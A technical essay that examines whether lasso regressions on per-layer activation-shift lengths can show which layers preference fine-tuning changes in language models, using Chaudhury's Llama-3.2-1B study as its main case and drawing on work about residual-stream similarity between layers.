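# How trustworthy are sparse regression claims about which layers fine-tuning changes

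## Layers, fine-tuning and the lasso

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an already trained neural network to a new purpose. For example, it can turn a model that continues text into one that answers questions. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside such networks, have asked where in a language model this adaptation takes place. Some use the lasso, a form of regression that keeps a few predictors and discards the rest. They measure how much each layer changed, regress the model's behaviour on those measurements, and conclude that fine-tuning acted in the layers the lasso keeps. This is a localization claim, meaning a claim that a behaviour, or a change made by training, sits in particular layers or components. *Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) makes such a claim based on a lasso that kept only one of sixteen layers. How much to trust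 a claim like this depends on how a language model's layers relate to one another and how the lasso handles very similar predictors.

### The residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers, its embedding. The list then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. Neither part overwrites the list. Each one reads it, computes an update and adds the update back in. If h_ℓ is the list for one token after layer ℓ, and u_ℓ is everything that layer ℓ adds, then

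h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + u_ℓ

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running state the residual stream and treat it as a channel through which the layers communicate. Applying the equation repeatedly from the bottom of the stack gives

h_ℓ = h_0 + u_1 + u_2 + … + u_ℓ

where h_0 is the embedding. After the last layer the model rescales the state and multiplies it by a matrix, which yields a probability for every possible next token. (Papers count layers differently. *Depth Memory* (2026) treats the attention part and the feed-forward part as two layers. Chaudhury's sixteen layers are whole blocks, each containing both.)

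The stream after layer 9 is the stream after layer 8 plus the term that layer 9 adds. Measurements at these two points therefore overlap heavily unless that term is very large.

### Base and tuned models

Preference tuning is fine-tuning that makes a model favour the responses people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually train a second model to predict human judgements and then reward the language model for scoring well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the second model and trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses directly. The model before tuning is the base model and the model afterwards is the tuned model. They have the same layers in the same order, so a researcher can run one text through both and compare them layer by layer. The difference between the two residual streams at a layer is the activation shift:

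d_ℓ = h_ℓ(tuned) − h_ℓ(base)

This shift is again a long list of numbers. The regressions use only its length as a vector, which gives one number per layer for each prompt. That discards the direction, so two shifts of equal length have the same value in the regression even if one pushes the model towards the preferred response and the other pushes it away.

The behaviour also needs a number. For a prompt x with a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the preference margin is

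log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)

The margin is positive when the model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the other. A margin of 0.7 means the preferred response is about twice as probable.

### Three meanings of "the layer that fine-tuning changes"

The phrase can refer to the layer whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) moved the most, the layer where the two models' activations differ the most, or the layer where a change causes the new behaviour, so that undoing the change would remove the behaviour. These can be different layers, but the meanings are easy to confuse.

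The residual stream explains why. Suppose tuning changed only the weights of layer 3. The activation shift would be zero at layers 1 and 2 and would first appear at layer 3. Layer 4 would then receive a different input and compute a different update, even though its own weights were unchanged, and the same would happen at each later layer. The shift could well be largest at layer 16. Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, saw changes spread this way when they trained adapters, small add-on modules, in a few layers of otherwise frozen models. Activations below those layers were bit-for-bit identical to the original model's, while activations at every layer above them differed.

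Even when fine-tuning changes the weights in every layer, the size of those changes does not determine where the activations will change. Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, found that representations changed more in layers nearer the output in 189 of 190 ordinary fine-tuning runs. To test whether larger weight updates in later layers explain this pattern, Billa rescaled the updates after every training step so that each layer moved by the same fraction of its own size. In Pythia-160m, a small language model trained further on predicting the next token, the increase towards the output disappeared. In GPT-2 medium, on the same task, it became slightly steeper. Larger updates to later layers therefore seem to explain the pattern in Pythia-160m but not in GPT-2 medium.

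How much a layer's weights change is also a poor guide to its effect on behaviour. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a 64-layer model to write programs, one under strict tests of efficiency and one under loose tests. The difference in weights between the versions was spread almost evenly over the layers, apart from the first two. But when they swapped layers between the versions, swapping the first or last quarter of the network had almost no effect, while the middle half accounted for the whole difference in behaviour. The study compared two tuned models, whereas the usual comparison is between a base model and a tuned one, but the lesson should carry over.

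The remaining pair is activations and causes. The most direct comparison of the two studied corrupted input, not fine-tuning. Labiosa and colleagues fed models text with typos and similar errors and recorded where the activations diverged from those for clean text. They then used activation patching, copying the clean activations into the corrupted run one layer at a time to see where this restored the right answer. On the two models where the procedure worked reliably, the layers with the most divergence tended to be the ones where patching helped least, with rank correlations between −0.72 and −0.88. But values at neighbouring layers move together, and after allowing for this, the researchers estimated that each correlation rested on effectively only three to five independent observations.

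*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports all three measurements. Weight changes and activation differences both peaked in the final layers, but exchanging blocks of layers between base and tuned models slightly favoured the middle. In one example, a test of general knowledge, exchanging the middle layers raised the score by 0.003, while exchanging the layers at either end lowered it by 0.001 or 0.002. I would not base a theory of fine-tuning on differences this small.

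A regression on activation shifts takes the second of these quantities as its input, but claims about where tuning acts are usually about the third. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) rightly distinguishes the two. Its worked example labels layer-by-layer divergence after fine-tuning as correlational evidence, which identifies a candidate location without establishing the cause.

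### How the lasso works

Take n prompts. For prompt i, let y_i be the outcome, such as the preference margin, and let x_iℓ be the length of the activation shift at layer ℓ. Linear regression predicts y_i with a weighted sum of the x_iℓ, and the weights β_ℓ are the coefficients. Ordinary least squares chooses the coefficients that minimize the squared error, and with real data it practically never sets one to exactly zero. The lasso, which Robert Tibshirani proposed in 1996, adds a charge for the size of the coefficients. It minimizes

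(1/2n) Σ_i (y_i − Σ_ℓ β_ℓ x_iℓ)² + λ Σ_ℓ |β_ℓ|

The number λ controls how strongly the lasso penalizes the size of the coefficients. At λ = 0 the lasso is ordinary least squares. As λ rises the coefficients shrink, and above some value all of them are zero. The analyst has to choose λ, and the number of layers with nonzero coefficients depends on that choice.

The exact zeros come from the kink in the absolute value at zero. With a single predictor, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, and an outcome with mean 0, let z be the average product of predictor and outcome. Least squares would set β = z. The lasso minimizes ½(z − β)² + λ|β|, which moves z towards zero by λ, stopping if it reaches zero. With λ = 0.2, a z of 0.5 becomes 0.3 and a z of 0.1 becomes 0. Moving the coefficient away from zero adds λ per unit to the penalty but reduces the squared-error term by at most |z| per unit, so the coefficient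 stays at zero when |z| ≤ λ. Ridge regression, an older method, penalizes the squared coefficient instead. A square is flat at zero, so a small first step adds almost nothing to the penalty, and ridge shrinks coefficients without removing any.

With many predictors, the lasso applies the same rule to the error left by the other predictors. A layer's coefficient stays at zero as long as the average product of its predictor with that error is at most λ in absolute value. A zero for layer 9 therefore means that layer 9 would add little once the selected layers are in the model, though it may still be related to the outcome.

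Analysts standardize the predictors first, usually to variance 1, because the penalty depends on their units. A predictor with values ten times as large needs a coefficient only a tenth as large to make the same prediction, so its penalty is also a tenth as large. Activation shifts often grow with depth, so a lasso fitted to their raw lengths would penalize the later layers less for reasons unrelated to their importance.

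### Two nearly identical layers

Suppose that the standardized shifts at layers 8 and 9 have a correlation of 0.99. Suppose also that the outcome depends only on the shift at layer 8, with a coefficient of 0.5, plus noise with variance 1. Here is how several pairs of coefficients would perform on new prompts.

| Coefficient of layer 8 | Coefficient of layer 9 | Mean squared error | Sum of absolute coefficients |
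|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.001 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.005 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | −1 | 1.020 | 2.5 |

All four fit about equally well, because pairs with the same sum make nearly the same predictions. The penalty rules out the last row, where two large coefficients mostly cancel. Such pairs occur in practice when the penalty is weak. Hesterberg, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression*, show one in data on 442 diabetes patients, where two blood measurements with a correlation of 0.90 received coefficients that grew rapidly in opposite directions with little effect on the predictions. But the first three rows all have the same penalty, so only tiny differences in fit determine which one the lasso selects.

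With 80 prompts, those differences are mostly noise. At λ = 0.1, the lasso keeps only layer 8 if that layer's average product with the outcome exceeds layer 9's by more than about 0.004. The true gap is 0.005, but the gap measured in a sample varies around that value with a standard deviation of about 0.016. With normally distributed noise, the lasso would keep only layer 8 in just over half of samples, only layer 9 in nearly three in ten, and both in the rest. A researcher whose sample led the lasso to keep only layer 9 would see one nonzero coefficient, at the wrong layer, and nothing in the output would reveal the mistake.

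A sparse lasso fit is also no evidence that only a few layers matter. If both layers mattered equally, with coefficients of 0.25 each, the lasso would keep both in only about one sample in five. Hesterberg and colleagues describe the lasso's general tendency to select just one predictor from a strongly correlated group.

### Predicting well and selecting correctly

Choosing layer 9 in this example raises the prediction error by half a percent. On 80 fresh prompts, that increase is about a third of the standard error of the comparison, so a test of predictive accuracy would almost never show that layer 9 is the wrong choice. Either layer is good enough for prediction, but the choice matters to anyone who wants to know where fine-tuning acted.

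In *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space*, Fan and Lv (2009) distinguish the accuracy of a model's estimated parameters from the accuracy of its predictions, and warn that strong correlation among predictors can lead an analyst to select the wrong model. The lasso can predict well under mild assumptions about the predictors. Recovering the right set of predictors requires much stronger assumptions, including the irrepresentable condition, which limits the correlation between relevant and irrelevant predictors.

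Analysts usually choose λ for prediction as well, using cross-validation. They fit the model on part of the data, measure its error on the rest, and keep the λ with the smallest error. Hesterberg and colleagues explain that a λ large enough to exclude every irrelevant predictor may also shrink the relevant coefficients so much that predictions get worse. The λ that predicts best is then smaller, and it lets in some irrelevant predictors with small coefficients. A low cross-validated error is therefore weak evidence that the selected layers are the right ones.

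Does a nonzero coefficient at one layer show that tuning acts there?

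## A lasso fit that selected one layer out of sixteen

Chaudhury takes a lasso fit that selected one layer out of sixteen as evidence about which layers fine-tuning changes. The study compares Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the version that Meta tuned to follow instructions. Both have sixteen layers, numbered 0 to 15. Chaudhury drew 80 pairs of responses from an Anthropic dataset in which human annotators had marked one response in each pair as preferred and the other as rejected. The pairs cover helpfulness and harmlessness.

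For each pair, Chaudhury ran both models and computed the length of the activation shift at the final token in every layer, which gave sixteen predictors. The lasso assigned layer 8 a coefficient of −0.18 and each of the other fifteen layers 0.00.

Chaudhury reads this result as "confirming a sparse and highly localized attribution pattern". The result also seemed to agree with the study's patching experiments, in which copying activations from the tuned model's middle layers into the base model raised the base model's preference margin. Chaudhury concludes that preference alignment passes through a bottleneck in the middle of the network, but acknowledges that the study covers one model family and part of one dataset, and tests only linear interventions on single layers.

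Those limits concern whether the result would hold elsewhere. A more basic question is whether the regression supports the claim even for this pair of models. Nobody appears to have published a re-analysis.

### The penalty and the units

Chaudhury chose λ by five-fold cross-validation over values from 0.0001 to 10. Chaudhury standardized the sixteen predictors and centered the outcome without rescaling it, so the coefficient is in units of log-probability. When the shift at layer 8 is one standard deviation longer, the predicted outcome is 0.18 lower. If the outcome is a preference margin, the preferred response is predicted to be about 16% less probable relative to the rejected one.

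Standardizing was the right choice because the shifts may grow with depth. However, Chaudhury does not report the λ that cross-validation picked, the model's predictive performance on held-out pairs, a confidence interval for the coefficient, or the correlations among the predictors. Chaudhury also calls the coefficient significant without describing a test.

Without the value of λ, we can't tell how much the lasso shrank the coefficient to reach −0.18. When the lasso keeps only one predictor, it shrinks that predictor's average product with the outcome by exactly λ, so the value before shrinkage was −(0.18 + λ). Across the candidate values of λ, that could be anywhere from about −0.18 to −10.18.

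Rounding adds a smaller uncertainty. A coefficient of 0.004 would appear as 0.00 in a table with two decimals, so the fit may have kept more than one layer. Chaudhury's abstract refers to "a small number of layers" with nonzero coefficients, while the results mention only layer 8.

### An unclear outcome

Chaudhury describes the outcome as the effect of patching on the preference margin. Patching one layer at a time gives a separate effect for each layer, so 80 pairs produce 1,280 effects. A lasso with sixteen predictors per pair needs one outcome per pair, and it is not clear how Chaudhury got a single outcome from each pair's sixteen effects.

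The outcome may have been the ordinary preference margin, which Chaudhury names as the target of a related regression in the same passage. In that case the lasso did not involve patching. Chaudhury may instead have averaged the patching effects over the layers, or used the effect of patching a single layer. Using a single layer would be the most worrying, because the choice of that layer could influence which predictor the lasso selected.

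Alternatively, the regression may have treated all 1,280 effects as separate rows, with each pair's predictors repeated sixteen times. For a fixed λ, this gives the same coefficients as averaging. But cross-validation could then split a pair's rows between the training and test data, so the held-out error would no longer measure performance on new pairs.

Chaudhury presents the regression and the patching experiments as convergent evidence. If the lasso's outcome variable came from patching, both results rest partly on the same measurements, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent methods would be.

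The predictors are also underspecified. Each pair contains two responses, and so two final tokens, but Chaudhury does not say which one the activation shift comes from.

### The negative sign

Layer 8's coefficient was negative, meaning that larger shifts at that layer were associated with lower outcome values. Chaudhury describes the lasso as picking out the layers "most predictive of alignment gains" and does not discuss the negative sign.

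Because layer 8 is the only predictor in the model, its coefficient must have the same sign as its simple correlation with the outcome. Pairs on which the two models differed more at layer 8 therefore tended to have lower outcomes in this sample. In a regression with several correlated predictors, the coefficient and the simple correlation can have opposite signs.

If tuning worked by pushing layer 8's activations towards preferred responses, a positive sign would be more natural. The negative sign makes other explanations worth checking, though it doesn't refute the localization claim, since the size of a shift doesn't indicate its direction. For example, the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the preference margin depends partly on how long the two responses are. If response length also affects the size of the activation shift, the margin and the shift size could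 be correlated even if tuning did nothing special at layer 8. Adding response length to the regression would be an easy way to check this.

### The tuned model and the low-rank test

Chaudhury's text says the Instruct model was made by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses, but a figure caption labels the same model "DPO", a form of preference tuning. The discrepancy matters because the claim is about preferences. An Instruct model also differs from its base in format, tone and willingness to answer questions. Even a correctly located difference between the two models might therefore come from learning to behave like an assistant rather than from learning which answers people prefer.

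Chaudhury also tested whether a few directions in the tuned activations could reproduce the patching effect. Chaudhury ran this test at layer 9, although the lasso had selected layer 8. The mismatch could be a matter of numbering, because layer 8 is the ninth layer when counting starts at 0, but a test at layer 9 can't show that layer 8 is special. The mean effect was 161.6 with four directions and 160.3 with the full activations, in units Chaudhury doesn't state. According to the text, those four directions account for about 15% of the variance, but the accompanying table gives a "variance ratio" of 0.986. These may be different quantities, but Chaudhury doesn't explain how they relate.

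### Sparsity was a choice

The lasso is often used when there are more predictors than observations, because ordinary least squares then has no unique solution. Chaudhury had 80 pairs and sixteen predictors, so if each pair was one row, least squares would have given every layer a coefficient and a standard error. Strongly correlated layers would have had large standard errors, which would have shown readers that the data could not separate their effects.

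Least squares also allows a test of whether the sixteen shifts jointly predict the outcome, and the test remains valid when the layers are correlated. With 80 observations, sixteen irrelevant predictors would explain about 20% of the variance by chance, and the shifts would have to explain about 31% to pass the usual 5% threshold. Without the result of such a test, or a held-out error, it is unclear whether the activation shifts predicted the outcome better than its mean did.

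Chaudhury also describes fitting a separate regression for each layer but reports no numbers from those fits. The sixteen results would show whether layer 8 did much better than its neighbours or only slightly better.

### What follows from the fit

Some of this can be recovered from the lasso's own conditions. Let z_ℓ be the average product of the standardized shift at layer ℓ and the centred outcome, and let r_ℓ be the correlation between the shifts at layers ℓ and 8. If layer 8 is the only layer with a nonzero coefficient, then

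z_8 = −(0.18 + λ)

and, for every other layer,

|z_ℓ + 0.18 r_ℓ| ≤ λ

Together these imply that |z_ℓ| is at most λ + 0.18|r_ℓ|, which is never more than |z_8|. So if the other coefficients were exactly zero, layer 8 had the strongest simple correlation with the outcome of any of the sixteen layers in this sample.

Layer 8's guaranteed lead over another layer is only 0.18(1 − |r_ℓ|), whatever the value of λ. If the shifts at layers 8 and 9 had a correlation of 0.95, that guaranteed lead would be 0.009. With λ = 0.1, z_8 would be −0.28 and z_9 could be as strong as −0.271. With λ = 0.01, z_8 would be −0.19 and z_9 would have to be between −0.181 and −0.161, so layer 9 would have to be nearly as good a predictor as layer 8, despite its coefficient of zero.

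The true lead may have been larger, but the published numbers don't show it. They show which layer ranked first in one sample, but they aren't evidence that tuning left the surrounding layers unaffected.

### Sparse selection in other studies

None of the closest studies fits a lasso to one activation-shift length per layer and then infers where fine-tuning acted. Related work applies similar penalties to other quantities, and the cases differ in where their predictors come from.

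In the nearest precedent, *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?* (2021), Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi looked for individual neurons that carry grammatical information. They studied three older language models, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, before and after fine-tuning on tasks such as judging a sentence's sentiment. For each model, they trained a classifier on the neurons of all thirteen layers (counting the embedding) to predict properties such as a word's part of speech. They used the elastic net, which combines the lasso and ridge penalties and so tends to spread weight over correlated predictors.

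The top 5% of neurons were enough to match the full network on part-of-speech tagging. After fine-tuning, the top neurons moved towards lower layers in RoBERTa and XLNet, but not in BERT. Durrani and colleagues also tested the 5% that the classifier had ranked last. In the original BERT, these reached 94.9% accuracy, compared with 96.0% for the top 5%. Neurons could therefore carry nearly all the relevant information and still get negligible coefficients, because other neurons carried it too. But in XLNet fine-tuned on one question-answering task, the bottom 5% reached only 10.3%, so this redundancy was not universal.

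Another example shows how directly an analyst's choices can produce sparsity. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) describes classifiers that combine activations from all layers using learned weights. When such a classifier used softmax, which gives every layer some weight, the weights tended to be spread out. The researchers switched to sparsemax, which can set weights to exactly zero, to encourage a focus on a few layers. This is a reasonable design for a classifier, but the resulting concentration comes partly from the choice of sparsemax.

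*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) also uses sparse regression, but on finer units than layers. It applies the method to features, which are patterns that a separate network extracts from the activations. In one fitted model, five features dominated and 82.2% of the coefficients were below 0.01 in absolute value. The regression selects features that predict an output and does not address what fine-tuning changed.

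The correlation problem is much smaller when the researcher sets the predictors. *ProxySPEX* (2025) fitted a lasso to the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention part. It took three layers at a time, or 96 heads, and measured the model's performance with 5,000 random subsets of those heads. Because the subsets were random, the correlation between the inclusion of one head and another would typically be only around 0.014. A lasso has a far better chance of separating these predictors than activation shifts that the models produce together.

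In *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024) learned multipliers that strengthen or weaken activations so that a model switches between a correct and an incorrect answer. A lasso-type penalty kept most multipliers near zero. For a 19-token prompt in the 48-layer GPT2-XL, intervening once per layer and token required 912 multipliers. In one example, the largest effects on the correct name occurred around layers 15 to 20. But Stoehr and colleagues caution that the results depend strongly on settings such as the weight of the penalty, and that an effective intervention at one location does not establish localization, because interventions elsewhere may work equally well.

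Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024), in *LoFiT*, used a similar penalty to choose which attention heads to fine-tune. They first learned scaling factors for all heads, then kept the 3% with the largest factors and trained only small additions to those heads' outputs. The selected heads clustered in runs of adjacent layers rather than in a single layer, and where those runs fell depended on the task.

Tuning the selected heads gave an average accuracy of 73.4% across three models and three tasks, compared with 69.4% for randomly chosen heads. Random heads did better in one of the nine comparisons. Selection clearly helped on average, but tuning random heads worked surprisingly well. The experiment shows where tuning can be effective when researchers restrict it to a few heads, which may differ from where unrestricted tuning acts.

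A penalty can instead apply to the weight changes. *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* (2018) did this for image-recognition networks with the group lasso, a version of the lasso that keeps or removes coefficients in whole groups. The penalty favored leaving groups of weights exactly at their original values during fine-tuning. A zero in this setting therefore means that the weights did not change, which a zero in Chaudhury's regression does not show.

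The most relevant comparison for Chaudhury's result is *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), which doesn't use a lasso. It studied the same two Llama models and learned which of the weight changes between them cause the tuned model to refuse harmful requests. Returning 2% of the 1B model's parameters to their base values removed most refusals. On a test of harmful requests, the score for helpful answers rose from 4.3 to 75.8, while scores on three tests of general ability changed little. In a larger 8B model, 1% was enough. But these results are no evidence that tuning acted mainly in layer 8. Arora and colleagues selected individual rows of weight matrices, not layers, so the 2% could be in one layer or spread over all sixteen, and refusal is only one of the behaviours that tuning produces.

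## How alike neighbouring layers are

Chaudhury didn't report how strongly the shifts at neighbouring layers correlate across prompts, but other researchers have measured how similar the residual stream itself is from layer to layer. In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) made this comparison using 10,000 passages of web text and sixteen language models.

### Effective depth

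For each passage, Gahtan and colleagues averaged a layer's states over the tokens, which gave them one vector per passage at each layer. They compared layers using centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let the matrices A and B hold the vectors from two layers, with one row per passage and the mean of each column subtracted. Then

CKA(A, B) = ‖BᵀA‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ ‖BᵀB‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 when the passages form the same arrangement at both layers, even if one layer has rotated or rescaled the whole arrangement. It is 0 when the two sets of vectors are uncorrelated.

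To summarize a model with L layers, the researchers averaged CKA over all pairs of layers that are k apart, called the result ϱ(k), and computed an effective depth:

D = L / (1 + 2 Σ_k (1 − k/L) ϱ(k)), with k running from 1 to L − 1

Statisticians use the same weighting to calculate how many independent observations a correlated series is equivalent to. D equals L if the layers have nothing in common, and 1 if they are identical up to rotation and scale.

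The seven models with at least 7 billion parameters have between 32 and 64 layers, yet their effective depths ranged only from 1.15 to 2.30. Of the two sixteen-layer models, OLMo-2-1B had an effective depth of 1.12 and an average CKA between adjacent layers of 0.97, while Pythia-1B had 1.46 and 0.91. The study did not include Llama-3.2-1B, the model in Chaudhury's regression, but Llama-3.1-8B, a larger related model, had an effective depth of 1.47 and an adjacent-layer CKA of 0.96.

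It would be a mistake to conclude that a 32-layer model does the work of one or two layers. Suppose that each layer's update is uncorrelated with every other layer's, and that all the updates have the same covariance. The stream after layer i then contains i updates, and the stream after a later layer j contains those same i updates plus j − i new ones. The CKA between the two is i/j. The denominator of D is the sum of the whole L × L table of CKA values, divided by L. For a given j, the values i/j for all earlier layers add up to (j − 1)/2. Counting each pair twice and adding the 1 on the diagonal gives j, so the table sums to L(L + 1)/2, and

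D = 2L / (L + 1)

This effective depth is below 2 however many layers the model has. It is 1.88 for 16 layers and 1.94 for 32. Layers that did unrelated work would still give a low effective depth, because each state contains all the updates before it.

Training explains little of the similarity between neighbouring layers. When Gahtan and colleagues compared nine trained models with versions that had random weights, the ratio D/L differed by at most 0.018. They also trained small 12-layer models that carried forward only a fraction of the incoming stream. Effective depth stayed about the same when the models carried forward three quarters of the stream. It rose when they carried forward half or a quarter, but those models predicted text no better than a table of character frequencies would.

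Fifteen of the sixteen real models were even more repetitive than the idealized one, with effective depths between 21% and 44% below 2L/(L + 1). The researchers attribute this gap largely to correlated updates, but its size depends on how it is measured. Llama-3.1-8B produces enormous activations at the first token, which can dominate an average over tokens. When the researchers rescaled every token's state to the same length before averaging, this model's gap grew from 24% to 41%. Chaudhury's regression used only the final token, so these averages may not apply to it.

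### Where the figure of 0.99 comes from

Gahtan and colleagues also cite an older result that puts the similarity of adjacent layers above 0.99. It comes from Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, and it is really a measure of linearity. They took the states at two consecutive layers, centred and scaled them to give matrices X and Y, and computed

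1 − min_A ‖XA − Y‖²

The matrix A can be any linear map, so a layer could rotate and stretch the states drastically and still score 1. The score fell considerably when the incoming stream was subtracted, leaving only what each layer added.

Other studies have used cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Deja Vu*, reported about 0.99 between consecutive layers of OPT-175B, a large model from Meta, from the second layer onwards. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) reports more than 0.95 in some later layers and labels them "idle". That label seems too strong, because accumulation alone produces a lot of similarity.

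A high cosine can also come from anisotropy, the tendency of a transformer's states to point in roughly the same direction whatever the input. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found cosines close to 1 between neighbouring layers of Llama 3.1 70B and attributed them to anisotropy. A large component shared by all prompts raises the cosine but doesn't affect a correlation across prompts, because it is constant. Subtracting the average state before computing the cosine removes this component. Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024) did this for image-recognition transformers in *Tracing Representation Progression*. Similarity still increased as layers got closer, but distant layers were almost orthogonal in a model trained on a large image dataset.

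Different measures can give very different answers about how alike two layers are. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) compares the input and final output of a small image transformer and reports a CKA of 0.58 but an ordinary entry-by-entry correlation of 0.05.

High similarity also extends well beyond immediate neighbours. Usama and Jung (2026), in *Beyond Adjacent Layers*, computed CKA for every pair of layers in thirteen language models and counted the pairs that reached 0.8. In Llama-3.2-3B, all 27 adjacent pairs and 327 of the 351 non-adjacent pairs did. In Qwen3-4B, 32 of 35 adjacent pairs and 114 of 595 non-adjacent pairs did. In both models, a larger proportion of adjacent pairs reached the threshold. Usama and Jung emphasize that similar non-adjacent pairs outnumber similar adjacent ones by 3.6 to 15.9 times, but a model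 with 28 layers has thirteen times as many non-adjacent pairs as adjacent ones.

### Similar streams and correlated shifts

The lasso's predictors are the lengths of the differences between two models' streams. None of these measurements gives the correlation between those lengths at neighbouring layers, because each model's stream can change little from one layer to the next while the difference between the two streams changes a lot.

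Suppose that on some prompt the state at layer 8 has length 100, and layer 9 adds an update of length 10 at right angles to it. The cosine between the two layers is then 0.995. Now suppose that fine-tuning shifts the state at layer 8 by a vector of length 1 and changes the update at layer 9 by a vector of length 2. The shift at layer 9 could have any length from 1 to 3, with hardly any effect on the cosine. The change in the shift's length doesn't determine the correlation between layers either. If the shift tripled in length from layer 8 to layer 9 on every prompt, the correlation between its lengths at the two layers would be exactly 1.

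Tuning barely changes the overall geometry of the stream. Gahtan and colleagues compared three pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, including Llama-3.1-8B, and found that D/L differed by at most 0.002 within each pair.

No study appears to have published the correlation matrix of activation-shift lengths across prompts, for Chaudhury's pair of models or any other. The closest measurement is in Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), *Transformer Dynamics*. They ran 1,000 text samples through Llama 3.1 8B and, for each of the 4,096 numbers in the final token's state, computed the correlation across samples between successive points in the residual stream. The correlations started above 0.8 and rose with depth. Like the missing matrix, these are correlations across inputs, but they compare single entries of one model's state. Each step also covers only half a layer, because they measured the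 stream twice per layer.

### What accumulation alone predicts

A simple model gives a rough idea of the missing correlation. Let s_ℓ be the length of the shift at layer ℓ, and let a_ℓ = s_ℓ − s_(ℓ−1) be the amount by which the length changes there. If tuning left the embeddings alone, s_0 is zero and

s_ℓ = a_1 + a_2 + … + a_ℓ

Assume that the increments a_ℓ are uncorrelated across prompts and all have variance v. Then s_i has variance iv and s_j has variance jv. For i < j, the two sums share their first i terms, so their covariance is iv. The correlation is therefore

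iv / √(iv · jv) = √(i/j)

The similarity between neighbouring layers rises from 0.71 for layers 1 and 2 to 0.94 for layers 8 and 9 and 0.97 for layers 15 and 16. Neighbours become harder to tell apart with depth because each new layer adds a smaller share of the total. The similarity between layers 1 and 16 is only 0.25.

If each layer instead added an independent, normally distributed random vector to the shift, the squared lengths of the shift at layers i and j (i < j) would have a correlation of i/j, which is 0.89 for layers 8 and 9. The correlation therefore depends on the choice of model even if the model's assumptions hold, and several of them probably don't.

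The assumption that each layer adds equal variance is doubtful near the output. Zhao and colleagues found that the average shift between base and tuned models grew steeply over the last five layers. When the variances are unequal, the correlation between neighbouring layers is the square root of the earlier layer's accumulated variance divided by the later layer's. A layer that added as much variance as all the earlier layers combined would have a correlation of only 0.71 with the layer before it.

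The increments may also be correlated. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the updates that layers add to the stream in seven model families. In five of them, including Llama 3, adjacent updates partly cancelled each other, with an average cosine of about −0.2. Gahtan and colleagues found a high CKA of 0.81 between adjacent updates in Llama-3.1-8B. The two results are compatible because CKA ignores sign. An update and its exact opposite have a CKA of 1. Neither study measured shifts between models. If adjacent increments in shift length had a correlation of −0.2, the correlation between the lengths at layers 8 and 9 would fall from 0.94 to 0.91. If they had a correlation of +0.2, it would rise to 0.96.

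Differences between prompts probably raise the correlation between layers. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes models fine-tuned to play a word-guessing game, whose activations shifted roughly three to five times as much on prompts from the game as on neutral prompts. If some prompts produce larger shifts than others at every layer, all sixteen predictors rise and fall together. If this common factor accounts for half the variance at every layer and the rest follows the accumulation model, the correlation is 0.97 between layers 8 and 9, and 0.62 instead of 0.25 between layers 1 and 16. Such a factor is plausible in Chaudhury's sample, which mixed helpfulness and harmlessness prompts.

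The correlation between neighbouring middle layers therefore seems likely to be between 0.9 and 1, but this is an inference from models of the stream. Anyone with the two Llama models and 80 prompts could measure it.

### Accumulated shifts and increments

Whether an effect looks sparse depends on which quantities go into the regression. The sixteen shift lengths and the sixteen increments contain the same information, since either set can be computed from the other. But an effect that needs one coefficient in a regression on one set may need several in a regression on the other.

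Suppose that the outcome depends on the accumulated shift at layer 8, with coefficient β. Because s_8 is the sum of the first eight increments,

β s_8 = β a_1 + β a_2 + … + β a_8

and a regression on increments needs eight equal coefficients. Now suppose that the outcome depends only on what happens at layer 8 itself, with coefficient γ. Then

γ a_8 = γ s_8 − γ s_7

and a regression on accumulated shifts needs two coefficients of opposite sign. The lasso's penalty treats the two cases very differently. With β and γ equal to 1 and increments of variance 1, standardizing the predictors gives these totals:

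| What the outcome depends on | Increments as predictors | Accumulated shifts as predictors |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulated shift at layer 8 | 8 coefficients, total size 8.0 | 1 coefficient, total size 2.8 |
| Increment at layer 8 | 1 coefficient, total size 1.0 | 2 coefficients, total size 5.5 |

Chaudhury used accumulated shifts, so a single coefficient at layer 8, taken literally, means that the increments at every layer up to and including layer 8 matter equally and the later ones don't matter. Chaudhury numbers layers from 0, so this covers nine of the sixteen layers, which is an odd basis for saying that tuning acts at one layer.

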